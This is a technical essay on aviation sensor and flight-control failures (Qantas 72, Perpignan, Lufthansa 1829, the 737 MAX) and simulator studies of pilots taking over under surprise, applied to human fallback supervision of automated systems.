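On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 carrying 315 people was cruising at 37,000 ft between Singapore and Perth in clear, smooth air. One of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), each of which houses an ADR and an inertial unit, began sending false values. According to the ATSB, the unit's processor was intermittently combining the value of one measurement with the label of another. This produced spikes lasting less than a second among otherwise correct data. The unit marked its inertial data as invalid but sent its air data, including the spikes, as valid.

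The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded in short bursts, although they were unlikely to both be correct, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated. He sensibly stopped trusting his own display and used the first officer's and standby instruments instead, but the flight-control computers were still using angle-of-attack data from the faulty unit.

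Two minutes after the spikes began, the elevators moved 10 degrees nose-down without any command from the pilots. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the recorder near the aircraft's centre of gravity registered −0.8 g, enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 ft before he returned it to its cruising level. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft lost another 400 ft in a second, weaker one. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened.

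Airbus reproduced the first dive in an engineering simulator. The sequence that matched the recorded elevator movement was this:

| Time from start of first spike | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| up to 1.2 s | back to normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the average of the two |
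| about 1.6 s | back to normal | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

Engineers include a rate limit to keep a sudden false jump out of the calculation. In the last row, the jump had entered through the one unfiltered sample, and the rate limit then slowed the return to the true value. The spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold, but the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds.

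Two functions responded to the false 26-degree angle of attack, and together they commanded 10 degrees of elevator. High angle-of-attack protection supplied 4 degrees. The other 6 came from a function that counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack. A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers drop to alternate law when the computed angle goes above 30 degrees, and high angle-of-attack protection is then lost. By the same averaging, reaching 30 degrees would have taken a spike of about 58 degrees.

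The aircraft switched to alternate law only around the time of the second dive, and it did so without the computers identifying the bad vane data. The command and monitoring channels of each computer sample the data at slightly different moments, so the spikes reached them at different times. The two channels then computed different elevator positions, and the computers registered faults in themselves. After the first dive, one primary computer lost its control of the elevators and another shut down. The crew reset the one that had shut down, following the instructions on the display. The second dive disabled the same functions in more computers, until the only one left to take charge could no longer run normal law.

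The crew saw messages about flight-control computers and an inertial fault, but none about the air data part of the faulty unit or about angle of attack. The pilots also lost automatic trim and wrongly concluded that the aircraft was in direct law.

### Why the algorithm passed review

Airbus added the 1.2-second hold to fix an earlier problem. The A330 and A340 had first used the angle-of-attack logic of the A320, certified in 1988, which had no hold. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong while vane 1 was right, and the computers rejected the ADR of vane 1. Airbus then redesigned the logic. It chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring, and it required a fresh reading before a second hold could begin so that the computers could not use old values indefinitely. Both choices were sensible,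 but the second led to the single unchecked sample.

Airbus's safety assessment of the flight-control system, which was more than 2,000 pages long, listed the outcome that injured the Qantas passengers, a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". The analysts classed this as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic. Regulators wanted such an event to happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours, and Airbus set a stricter target of less than once in a billion. The analysts believed it could happen only if two ADRs supplied wrong angles at the same time, and they calculated that this met the target.

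The ATSB looked at each kind of check that might have corrected that belief. One kind starts from the known ways a component can fail and works forward to their effects. The ADIRU's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among its failure modes, and in Airbus's experience a flight might produce a few isolated spikes at most. Another kind starts from the dangerous outcome and works backward to its possible causes. This relies on engineers' judgement, and there was little guidance at the time on how to exercise it. Simulations and test flights covered the case that had prompted the redesign and checked that nothing else had broken. Nobody would have tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a problem. The European regulator, EASA, told the investigators that certifying authorities would not normally look closely at a change of this sort, because manufacturers generally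 present only the final design.

The ATSB thought that the reviewers could probably have found the flaw by working systematically through every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially when it switched between modes. Such checking would be a huge task for a whole flight-control system, but this was a small change to a safety-critical part. The investigators could not establish how much of this checking Airbus had done. They were less convinced that better written requirements would have helped. A requirement to withstand any single failure would probably have led to no extra tests, because Airbus already assumed that the design met it.

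Whether the system was safe enough depends on the standard applied. The A330 and A340 fleets had flown more than 28 million hours with this flaw and had one such accident, a rate of at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is within the regulators' range for a hazardous event but roughly 36 times Airbus's own target, although a rate based on one accident is imprecise. The ATSB judged it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. Below 500 ft, the high angle-of-attack protection waits two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected any spike that long.

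Within days, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off both the air data and inertial parts of a unit that showed this kind of fault. The permanent fix removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check for oscillating readings (ATSB, 2011, safety actions). An ADR that fails the check stays rejected for the rest of the flight.

Investigators never learned what triggered the fault in the unit. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration and electromagnetic interference unlikely. They could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck one of the chips, but they warned that such strikes were a continuing risk as electronic components shrank. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise without a command from its crew. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls, and that around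 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family might be affected. In an emergency directive, EASA named a malfunction in one of the elevator and aileron computers as a possible contributing factor and required airlines to replace or modify the computers concerned before the aircraft returned to normal service. If that explanation is right, the false data arose inside the computer, where comparing vane readings would not have caught them.

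### Perpignan: a protection that could not trigger

Airbus had calculated that two ADRs on an A330 would almost never be wrong together. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two angle-of-attack vanes on an A320 froze within two minutes of each other. The A330 calculation used the ADIRU makers' failure analyses, and water inside a vane's housing is a fault outside the ADIRU.

XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft, which it had leased from Air New Zealand. Workers at Perpignan had repainted it and, on 24 November 2008, rinsed off the dust without covering the vanes, which the cleaning procedure required. Water got into the housings of vanes 1 and 2. Three days later the aircraft took off on a flight to check its systems, with two German airline pilots, an Air New Zealand pilot and four other people on board. The two vanes stuck soon after it levelled off at 32,000 ft, at 4.2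 and 3.8 degrees according to James Albright, a pilot who reproduces the BEA's timeline and findings on his website. These were normal angles for cruise, and they agreed with each other, so the monitoring raised no alarm.

One symptom did appear in the cockpit. The aircraft estimates its weight both from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. When the two estimates diverged, a message to check the weight appeared on a secondary display. The crew didn't notice it, and only a very alert pilot would have inferred from it that two vanes had frozen.

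The checks included a deliberate approach to the stall to show that the protections worked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's report, the pilot slows the aircraft by about 1 kt per second. The automatic trim should stop at an angle of attack called alpha prot, and the engines should go to full thrust automatically at a slightly higher angle. With the stick held fully back, the aircraft should settle at alpha max, just short of the stall. Airbus test crews do this at 10,000 ft or higher, after a briefing on the minimum speeds to expect. The Perpignan crew had no training for such flights. They were improvising because air traffic control had refused their earlier manoeuvres, and they began the check at about 4,000 ft while also preparing an approach.

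The speeds shown on the display could not warn them either. The computers work out the speed for alpha prot from the current speed and the measured angle. For level flight the calculation is roughly

V_prot = V · √(Cl(α) / Cl(α_prot)),

where V is the airspeed, Cl the lift coefficient, α the measured angle and α_prot the angle at which protection begins. If α is stuck, the square root is a constant smaller than one. The displayed limit then falls in step with the airspeed, and the aircraft can never reach it. The BEA found exactly this proportionality in the displayed limits.

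The captain kept pulling back, waiting for the protection to activate. The speed fell below 107 kt, the true minimum for that weight and configuration, and seven seconds later, at 99 kt, vane 3, which was working normally, triggered the stall warning. The automatic trim should have stopped at alpha prot, but had instead moved the horizontal tail to its nose-up limit. When the captain applied full thrust, as he had learned to do near a stall, the engines pushed the nose up further, and the elevators could not overcome the tail.

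The aircraft was rolling violently and its three airspeed readings diverged, which the computers treated as a failure of all three ADRs. Ten seconds after the stall warning, they switched to direct law, which has no automatic trim. A message to use the manual trim appeared, but nobody touched the trim wheel. The aircraft pitched up to 57 degrees, stalled again and hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing everyone on board.

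The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration, with frozen vanes that prevented the protections from acting. The crew had the minimum speeds on paper, which gave them a limit that did not depend on the vanes, but the investigators noted that the crew did not use those speeds to stop the check. On a normal passenger flight, a blocked protection would have mattered only if the crew had made some other serious mistake. At Perpignan, the crew approached the stall on purpose because they trusted the protection to work.

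The recommendations that followed, listed in the summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, covered the regulation of check flights, crew training near the stall, warnings about changes of control law and more realistic tests of equipment. None of them involved a different way of detecting two vanes stuck at the same angle.

### Lufthansa flight 1829: two frozen vanes outvote the third

The same pair of vanes froze on an Airbus A321 on 5 November 2014, and this time the protection acted when it should not have. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, describes the event in its *Interim Report* (2015). Lufthansa flight 1829 had left Bilbao with 109 people on board. About eight minutes into the climb, the angle reading from vane 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees, and about a minute later the reading from vane 2 stuck at 4.6. Airbus concluded from the flight data that the vanes had frozen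 in air at −35 °C. An examination at the vane manufacturer found no dirt, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

A stuck angle-of-attack vane can either prevent the protection from acting or trigger it, depending on the Mach number. The protection acts when the measured angle exceeds alpha prot, which, like the stall-warning threshold, falls as the Mach number rises. At Perpignan the aircraft was slowing down, so alpha prot stayed far above the frozen value. Flight 1829 was still climbing and accelerating, so alpha prot fell until it reached the frozen value.

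The commander noticed that the band marking the protected speeds was growing unusually fast on his display. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate, which made things worse, and then disconnected the autopilot. At that moment the Mach number was 0.675, alpha prot was 4.2 degrees, and the computers were using an angle of attack of about 4.5 degrees. With the autopilot on, the protection engages only when the angle is one degree above alpha prot. Disconnecting the autopilot removed that margin, so the protection engaged immediately and pushed the nose down.

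The aircraft went from 4.5 degrees nose-up to 3.5 degrees nose-down and descended at up to 4,000 ft per minute. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, with little effect. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he told the commander, who took over and pulled fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 ft after losing about 4,000 ft.

When the protection is active, the stick no longer commands load factor. It commands an angle of attack, from alpha prot with the stick released to alpha max with the stick fully back. On flight 1829, alpha max was 5.8 degrees at the moment the dive began. If the scale between the two is linear, the pilot had to ask for at least 4.5 degrees to stop the nose from dropping:

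(4.5 − 4.2) / (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19,

or about a fifth of the stick's travel. The dive then raised the Mach number to 0.79, which lowered both limits, and the pilots had to hold the stick about two thirds back just to fly level. If the gap between the limits had stayed the same, alpha max would by then have been about 5.0 degrees, only half a degree above the frozen reading. Had it fallen below that reading, even full back stick would have failed. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2015) describes this as the worst case and warns that it could lead to loss of control.

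The computers' voting logic made the error permanent by rejecting the correct sensor. The A321's elevator and aileron computers compare each vane with the mean of all three, and they use vanes 1 and 2 as long as both remain accepted. Suppose the working vane 3 read 1.4 degrees during the dive (an invented value). The mean is then (4.2 + 4.6 + 1.4) / 3 = 3.4, and the vanes differ from it by 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 degrees. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so a vane alone on one side of the mean deviates by as much as the other two combined. As the nose went down, the true angle fell, and vane 3's reading moved further from those of the two frozen vanes. A minute after the protection engaged, the computers rejected ADR 3, the only one with a correct angle.

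The pilots then held the stick back for most of an hour. They checked their airspeed against the pitch and thrust tables, which confirmed it, and found no suitable procedure in the handbook. There was a fault message for vane 3, and the airline's technicians, who were exchanging text messages with the crew, first suggested switching off ADR 3 if necessary. The crew did so, nothing changed, and they switched it back on. The technicians then looked at the three angles that the aircraft had transmitted automatically, and wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be the frozen ones. Five minutes later they added that switching off ADR 2 might be enough.

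The crew switched off one of the three air data references (ADRs) at 08:59, about 55 minutes after the dive began. The computers had already rejected ADR 3, so only one remained, and the aircraft dropped into alternate law, which removed the protection. The stick returned to neutral, the automatic trim and autopilot worked again, and the crew flew on and landed normally. They had overridden a hard limit, but only by disabling sensor data that the protection needed.

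Airbus turned this improvisation into a procedure a month later. Its December 2014 bulletin told A320-family crews to switch off two of the three ADRs in such a case, and it sent similar instructions to A330 and A340 operators. EASA made the procedure compulsory before the next flight. Its May 2015 directive also required airlines to replace the two pilots' vanes if they were the type fitted to flight 1829, which appeared more susceptible to bad weather. The older type could stay in the standby position. The US Department of Transportation lists an American rule with the same purpose. EASA has since superseded its 2015 directive.

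Better vanes reduce the chance that two freeze at once, and vanes of two different makes are less likely to fail together than three of the same make. But the pilots' two vanes were still identical, and if both stuck, they could still outvote the third. In that case, the switch-off procedure helps only if the crew works out what is happening while the aircraft is diving.

### One vane and no vote: the Boeing 737 MAX

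The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which caused its accidents, used only one of them on any flight. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s and made the nose rise too readily at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to restore the handling that certification rules require, not as a stall protection in the Airbus sense. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the vane's reading was high, MCAS turned the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds to push the nose down.

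MCAS could do this repeatedly because of how it reset. It stopped when a pilot trimmed the nose back up with the switches on the control wheel, but if the vane's angle reading was still high five seconds later, it started again from the tail's new position. A vane that stayed wrong therefore led to a series of nose-down pushes, and any movement the pilots didn't undo carried over into the next. If they reversed 2 degrees of every 2.5, for example, the tail would be 2.5 degrees further nose-down after five rounds than at the start.

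Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a false reading from a single vane set off MCAS. The BEA, which took part in the Ethiopian investigation, accepted this sequence but objected to the final report. According to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*, the BEA said that the emergency began directly after take-off, when the left vane failed, and that the report neglected what the crew did before MCAS first acted. According to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*, the BEA found that the pilots barely coordinated and never discussed a diagnosis. They also left the thrust high, and the resulting speed made the aircraft extremely hard to control by hand.

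These criticisms do not excuse the design. To stop a runaway tail, pilots had to cut off the electric trim with two switches and move the tail by hand, using a wheel that becomes very hard to turn at high speed. Boeing had counted on them to recognise the problem and do this quickly, much as Airbus had counted on pilots to handle a loss of airspeed readings. Nothing on board could find the fault for the 737 MAX pilots, because MCAS did not use data from the second vane.

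Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack vanes and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It allows one activation for each high-angle event and limits the tail movement so that the pilot can always counter it with the control column. The comparison can't identify which vane is wrong, but it only has to detect a disagreement because the aircraft remains flyable without MCAS.

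### What the degraded mode did in each case

Where there was a degraded mode, it did not always help. Alternate law solved the problem on flight 1829, but at Perpignan the change to direct law added to the problem.

| Type of error | Case | False data | What the degraded mode did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection withdrawn | Air France 447 | airspeed from three iced probes | engaged almost at once and left the aircraft flyable, but let the pilot stall it |
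| Protection wrongly applied | Qantas 72 | spikes from one of three units | arrived around the second dive, through faults the computers registered in themselves |
| Protection wrongly applied | Lufthansa 1829 | two of three vanes frozen | did not engage by itself; ended the false protection once the crew forced it |
| Automatic function wrongly applied | 737 MAX | one vane, with no comparison | did not exist as an automatic step; pilots had to cut off the electric trim |
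| Protection absent without notice | Perpignan | two of three vanes frozen | engaged after the stall warning and left the tail at its nose-up limit for the crew to trim by hand |

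## Simulator experiments on pilots who must suddenly take over

In most of these cases the degraded mode left control to a pilot, who had to notice the change, understand it and fly by hand. In runtime assurance terms, that pilot is the fallback controller. Engineers can analyse a hand-written fallback controller on paper, but they have to measure how a pilot performs. An accident involves a single crew with no comparison group, whereas in a simulator researchers can give many pilots the same failure and change one condition at a time.

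### The same stall, announced and unannounced

NASA researchers gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies that matched those in their regular training. The pilots took longer to respond when an emergency came unexpectedly. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that the NASA researchers did not report checking whether the unexpected events surprised the pilots. Their own experiment included such a check.

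The experimenters briefed 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, on stall recovery and gave them eight practice upsets, the last of which they repeated until they got it right. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, with half the pilots taking the expected one first. In both runs, a simulated tailwind cut airspeed by 75 kt in five seconds while the tail trim moved nose-up without the pilot's knowledge. Before the expected stall, the experimenters told the pilot that it would come at a certain landmark. Before the surprise stall, they said that a new part of the session, about illusions of motion, had begun. They then asked for a motion-sickness rating just as the stall began, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the displays.

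The researchers then checked the recordings against four steps taken from the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) recovery procedure.

| Step | Pilots who did it, stall announced | Pilots who did it, stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect automatic thrust well before any large control input | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down first, without strong roll or rudder inputs at the same moment | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
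| Push far enough and long enough to stop the stall warning and keep it from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Cohen's d expresses such a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. For a yes-or-no outcome it can be derived from the odds. The odds of pushing the nose down first were 16 to 4 when the pilots expected the stall and 6 to 14 when they did not, so

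d ≈ ln[(16/4) / (6/14)] / 1.81 ≈ 1.23,

where 1.81 converts the logarithm of an odds ratio into standard deviations. For the other steps d was between about 0.6 and 0.85. No pilot completed more steps when surprised, and 14 of the 20 completed fewer.

These pilots had practised the recovery minutes earlier, so they had not forgotten it. The researchers propose that people store a procedure together with the kind of situation it belongs to, which they call a frame. A pilot attending to an illusion of motion is in a different frame and has to abandon it before the stall procedure comes to mind, which takes effort and time. The first control input came after 4.1 seconds in the surprise run and 2.0 seconds in the announced one, although the distraction accounts for part of the delay.

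This fits the BEA's finding that the crew of flight 447 never started a procedure they had practised some months before. The simulated stall also dropped one wing, and at least one surprised pilot failed the second step because he put in full aileron as he pushed the nose down. The co-pilot of flight 447 was also preoccupied with the aircraft's roll. But every pilot in the simulator recovered, losing about 1,700 ft when surprised and 1,500 ft when warned. Surprise made their recoveries untidy, but it doesn't explain why a pilot would keep pulling back through 54 seconds of stall warning.

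### Startle, and what a startled pilot hears

Psychologists distinguish surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, the bodily stress reaction to something sudden and intense. The autopilot alarm on flight 447 could have caused both. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of the two. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights alone in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. The events included a lightning strike, cargo breaking loose at take-off and a false stall alarm after a bird strike. The pilots heard a digit through their headsets every two and a half seconds and pressed a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers compared these reaction times with those recorded on the runway to gauge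 how much mental capacity the pilots had to spare.

Chen and colleagues found that pilots who rated an event as more startling answered more slowly, but found no significant link between surprise and reaction time. This is a correlation, so it can't establish that startle caused the delay, and the pilots had been told to put flying first. The result is still relevant to flight 447, whose crew received the stall warning mainly by ear.

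This finding need not conflict with the stall experiment, which isolated surprise imperfectly. The surprised pilots in that experiment rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10, against 1.4 in the announced run, but their startle ratings also rose, from 1.2 to 4.3. The two experiments also measured different abilities. Recovering from an unexpected stall requires pilots to change how they understand the situation, whereas answering "odd" or "even" does not.

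### Lost practice and half-automated flight

An older worry about automation is that pilots who rarely fly by hand lose that skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two of them ever practised with all the automation off, yet the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact.

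The pilots did much worse at the reasoning that goes with flying by hand. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. The pilots knew how to operate the older radio equipment, but many failed to keep track of where they were and what came next.

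Partial automation also caused errors. On the missed approach, pilots who steered by hand while following the flight director, with automatic thrust engaged, missed 12 of 32 speed targets by more than 10 kt. When they flew without the flight director and worked the thrust levers themselves, they missed two of 32. Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots were too busy in this phase of flight to scan their instruments well. For similar errors during the arrival, they suspect that pilots may misunderstand automatic thrust when it is on without the autopilot. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an unclear mode, although nobody told the pilots the wrong mode or changed it without their knowledge. Flight 447's crew faced a worse combination of locked engine thrust, a changed control law and flight director bars that disappeared and reappeared.

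The experimenters then disabled the messages that normally announce instrument failures and introduced three faults. The first two affected only the instruments of the pilot being tested. In the third, they blocked the whole pressure-sensing system, so all the airspeed readings were wrong but agreed.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Flew into trouble | Diagnosed the fault |
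|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their heading | 9 |
| All airspeeds false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning | 15 |

The airspeed row shows that pilots can notice a fault and still fail to handle it. Every pilot said something was wrong and almost all eventually worked out what it was, but 15 of the 16 followed the false speed until they set off the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column when the aircraft nears a stall. Half the pilots set it off four or more times, and one did so 13 times. Both co-pilots on flight 447 also noticed the false speeds quickly but did not set the right pitch and thrust.

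Fourteen of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stick shaker, although only five added thrust, whereas the flight 447 co-pilot pulled back in response to the stall warning. A 747 warns of a stall by shaking the control column, while an A330 warns mainly by sound. The flight 447 co-pilot had also just heard two warnings cut out, which the 747 pilots had not. The experiment did not vary the type of warning or whether earlier warnings had cut out, so either might explain the different response, as might fear.

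The experiment is incomplete evidence that automation erodes skill, because it had no comparison group of pilots who fly without automation and nobody tested these 16 early in their careers. Some of them may never have been good at sorting out strange instrument readings. Casner and colleagues also looked for a link indirectly, by asking the pilots about every two minutes whether their thoughts were on the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session set off the stick shaker more often (r = 0.76, or 58% of the variation between pilots). This could mean that habitual inattention lets the skill decay, or that some pilots are simply less engaged and less able. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling indications in recurrent training did no better than the rest.

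### Losing air data at 35,000 feet

*A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (Gillen, 2016), a doctoral dissertation at the University of North Dakota, tested the scenario closest to flight 447. Twenty of its two-pilot crews, recruited from a large US airline, flew in cloud and light turbulence at 35,000 ft, with reports of icing on the way down. Their air data failed for a few seconds, the automatic flight system disconnected, and an engine fire warning sounded. Before the test, eleven of the crews had a briefing on safe pitch, power and bank settings and about an hour of simulator practice with different emergencies. The other nine did not have this training.

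Gillen scored each crew from 1 to 5, where 3 met the FAA's standard for airline pilots. The untrained crews averaged 2.67 and the trained crews 3.73, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations (p = 0.003). No crew lost control. Among 20 other crews who flew a second scenario, a landing-gear failure with little fuel left, the untrained crews averaged 2.60 and the trained crews 3.70.

The measured effect is probably somewhat overstated. Gillen judged the crews himself, and he almost certainly knew which ones he had trained, because they were supposed to say a memory aid aloud during the test. The 95% confidence interval for the untrained crews' average is roughly 2.1 to 3.2, which includes the FAA standard, so the data do not establish that ordinary crews fall below it. All the crews came straight from their regular recurrent training and were probably sharper than usual.

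Of the five components of the score, the quality of the crew's diagnosis best predicted the overall result at high altitude. This is weak support for the BEA's emphasis on diagnosis, because the overall score included the diagnosis score and some correlation was inevitable. More tellingly, 35 of the 40 pilots who flew the two scenarios agreed in Gillen's questionnaire that they knew the right pitch and power settings for each phase of flight, and none disagreed. Airbus's safety case for lost airspeed relied on this knowledge, but pilots' confidence that they have it seems to be a poor guide to whether they will use it when an alarm goes off.

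### Can training make the handover safer?

Gillen trained crews in one general response, while researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether varied practice helps pilots more than repetition. Twenty airline pilots each spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft. Ten met the failures in a mixed order, with changing winds and little advance information. The other ten knew which failure was coming and practised it repeatedly. All twenty then faced a new combination in which an engine lost power and then the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots who had varied practice landed on the runway. Of the other ten, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

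Before that test, the same pilots had faced an airspeed indicator that drifted slowly away from the true speed, a fault that neither group had practised. Varied practice made no significant difference, with the two groups taking an average of about 118 and 136 seconds to name the fault. Varied practice seems to teach principles that carry over to related problems, and these pilots had learned about uneven thrust, which did not help with a false airspeed.

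Another approach is to teach pilots how to steady themselves. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 airline pilots a procedure called COOL. The pilot calms down by breathing and relaxing the shoulders, observes and calls out the basic readings, outlines what might be wrong, and leads by making a plan. These pilots practised it on failures, and a control group of 12 practised the same failures without it. Each pilot then flew four surprising scenarios alone.

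The COOL pilots made better decisions, such as configuring the aircraft early for landing or allowing a longer final approach. They met 60% of the researchers' criteria for good decisions, against 34% in the control group. But they were worse at the immediate task of controlling the aircraft, meeting 55% of the criteria against 78%. Calculated from the published averages, both differences are a little over one standard deviation. When cargo shifted at take-off and the nose reared up, five of the eight COOL pilots with usable recordings began reading out their instruments before they had regained control, although the experimenters had told them that flying came first.

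The procedure did not improve diagnosis. In a scenario with a drifting airspeed reading, six pilots in each group still had the throttles fully open after two minutes, although the correct pitch and power settings were on a checklist in the cockpit. The false readings on flight 447 lasted about a minute at most. The comparison is inexact, because a slow drift is harder to spot than a sudden drop of more than 200 kt, but it suggests that crews can't be relied on to diagnose a fault before it ends.

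Similar methods have already reached airlines. Pilots in a training trial published by EASA rated one of them 8.3 out of 10 on average, but Landman and colleagues note that the pilots' task was to carry out the method properly, not to make the best decisions. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 airline pilots who use one such method, the Reset Method, in daily operations. The pilots felt that it reduced stress and prepared them better. One reason they gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the startle paradox, meaning that the technique is hardest to apply when it would help most. Their evidence is pilots' opinions, so it doesn't show whether the method prevented any errors.

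### How far the simulator results can be trusted

All of these experiments are small, and the pilots were mostly volunteers who knew that they were in a simulator with researchers watching and did not fear dying. In the stall experiment, anxiety ratings were low, at 3.3 out of 10 when the stall was announced and 4.1 when it was not, and heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both runs. Under these conditions, pilots probably performed better than they would in a real emergency.

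Other features of the experiments made the pilots' task harder. The Delft pilots flew alone in a small propeller aircraft with which they had little experience. The co-pilot in the 747 experiment was working for the researchers and would not offer advice, whereas the left-seat pilot of flight 447 did tell his colleague to go back down. On balance, the experiments could overstate or understate how often pilots would fail at a given task, so the percentages can't be read as failure rates for airline flights. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable, because both groups of results came from the same simulator under the same artificial conditions.

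The experiments also did not test one part of the BEA's account. None of them varied the number of alarms, compared a display that names the failed sensor with one that lists its consequences, or tested an angle-of-attack indicator. Gillen added an engine fire warning, but every crew in that scenario heard it, and Casner and colleagues removed the failure messages for everyone. It is plausible that a clear message about airspeed would have helped the crew of flight 447, but that claim still rests on the investigators' reasoning about one flight.

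### Naming a person as the fallback

A designer who makes a human supervisor the fallback for a learned controller needs to estimate how often that person will respond correctly. Tests in which the supervisor expects the handover will overestimate this. In the stall experiment, 80% of pilots made the right first move when warned and 30% did when surprised, although both tests required the same skill and took place on the same afternoon. The rate for surprised pilots is the one that applies to a real handover, and it is likely to be even lower for people without thousands of hours of flying experience.

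The estimate must also include the supervisor's response time. If a machine is moving at speed v towards the edge of the region from which it can recover, and the supervisor needs a time t to respond, the monitor must hand over at a distance of at least v·t from that edge. At 3 m/s, an invented speed for a delivery robot, the pilots' 2.0 seconds when warned would require about 6 m, and their 4.1 seconds when surprised about 12 m. These are times to a first control movement, which may be the wrong one. Part of the pilots' delay came from looking away, but a supervisor who watches several robots will often be looking away too. If the supervisor must also work out which sensor has failed, the relevant time is the two minutes or so that pilots needed to identify a drifting airspeed.

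The supervisor is more likely to fail when the network does, because conditions strange enough to confuse a trained network are likely to surprise the person too. If those conditions have corrupted the sensors, the supervisor's display will also show the same false readings that the monitor receives. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would make the system look much safer than it is.

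Pilots in the experiments handled the first seconds badly, and the COOL pilots handled them worse than the others but made better plans afterwards. This suggests letting an automatic fallback that does not need the suspect sensor hold the machine steady through that period, while the supervisor decides what to do next. The A330's control law came close to this in the BEA's simulation of flight 447 without pilot inputs. The supervisor would still need to know that the machine was stable and that there was time to think. They would also need practice with different kinds of unannounced sensor faults, since the Delft pilots' practice with engines and rudders did not help them with airspeed.

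## Theory: what a monitor can decide when its sensors are corrupted

An automatic fallback can hold a machine steady while its supervisor works out what has gone wrong, but only if a runtime monitor triggers it in time. The monitor has only sensor readings to work from, and control theorists have established fairly precisely how many of those readings can be wrong before no monitor can make the right decision.

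### Three probes in one cloud

The case for redundant sensors rests on multiplying small probabilities. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that each of an aircraft's three pitot probes fails on one flight in 10,000, independently of the others. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that two fail on the same flight is about

3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or 3 in 100 million. Now suppose that a tenth of each probe's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a cloud of ice crystals. The chance of meeting it on a given flight is a tenth of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is more than 300 times the first figure.

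The tenth of failures that the probes share dominates the result, so other improvements help less. A fourth probe of the same design would leave the 1 in 100,000 figure unchanged. Making every probe twice as reliable would halve it, and cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would divide it by ten. The shared fraction is also the hardest number to estimate, because multiple failures are rare and engineers may see very few before an accident.

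Travé-Massuyès, Jauberthie and Alcalay, researchers at Airbus and the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, warn that redundant air data sensors are prone to fail together from a common fault, especially if the faults are simultaneous and coherent. Coherent faults produce false readings that agree with each other, so a vote among the sensors can accept them.

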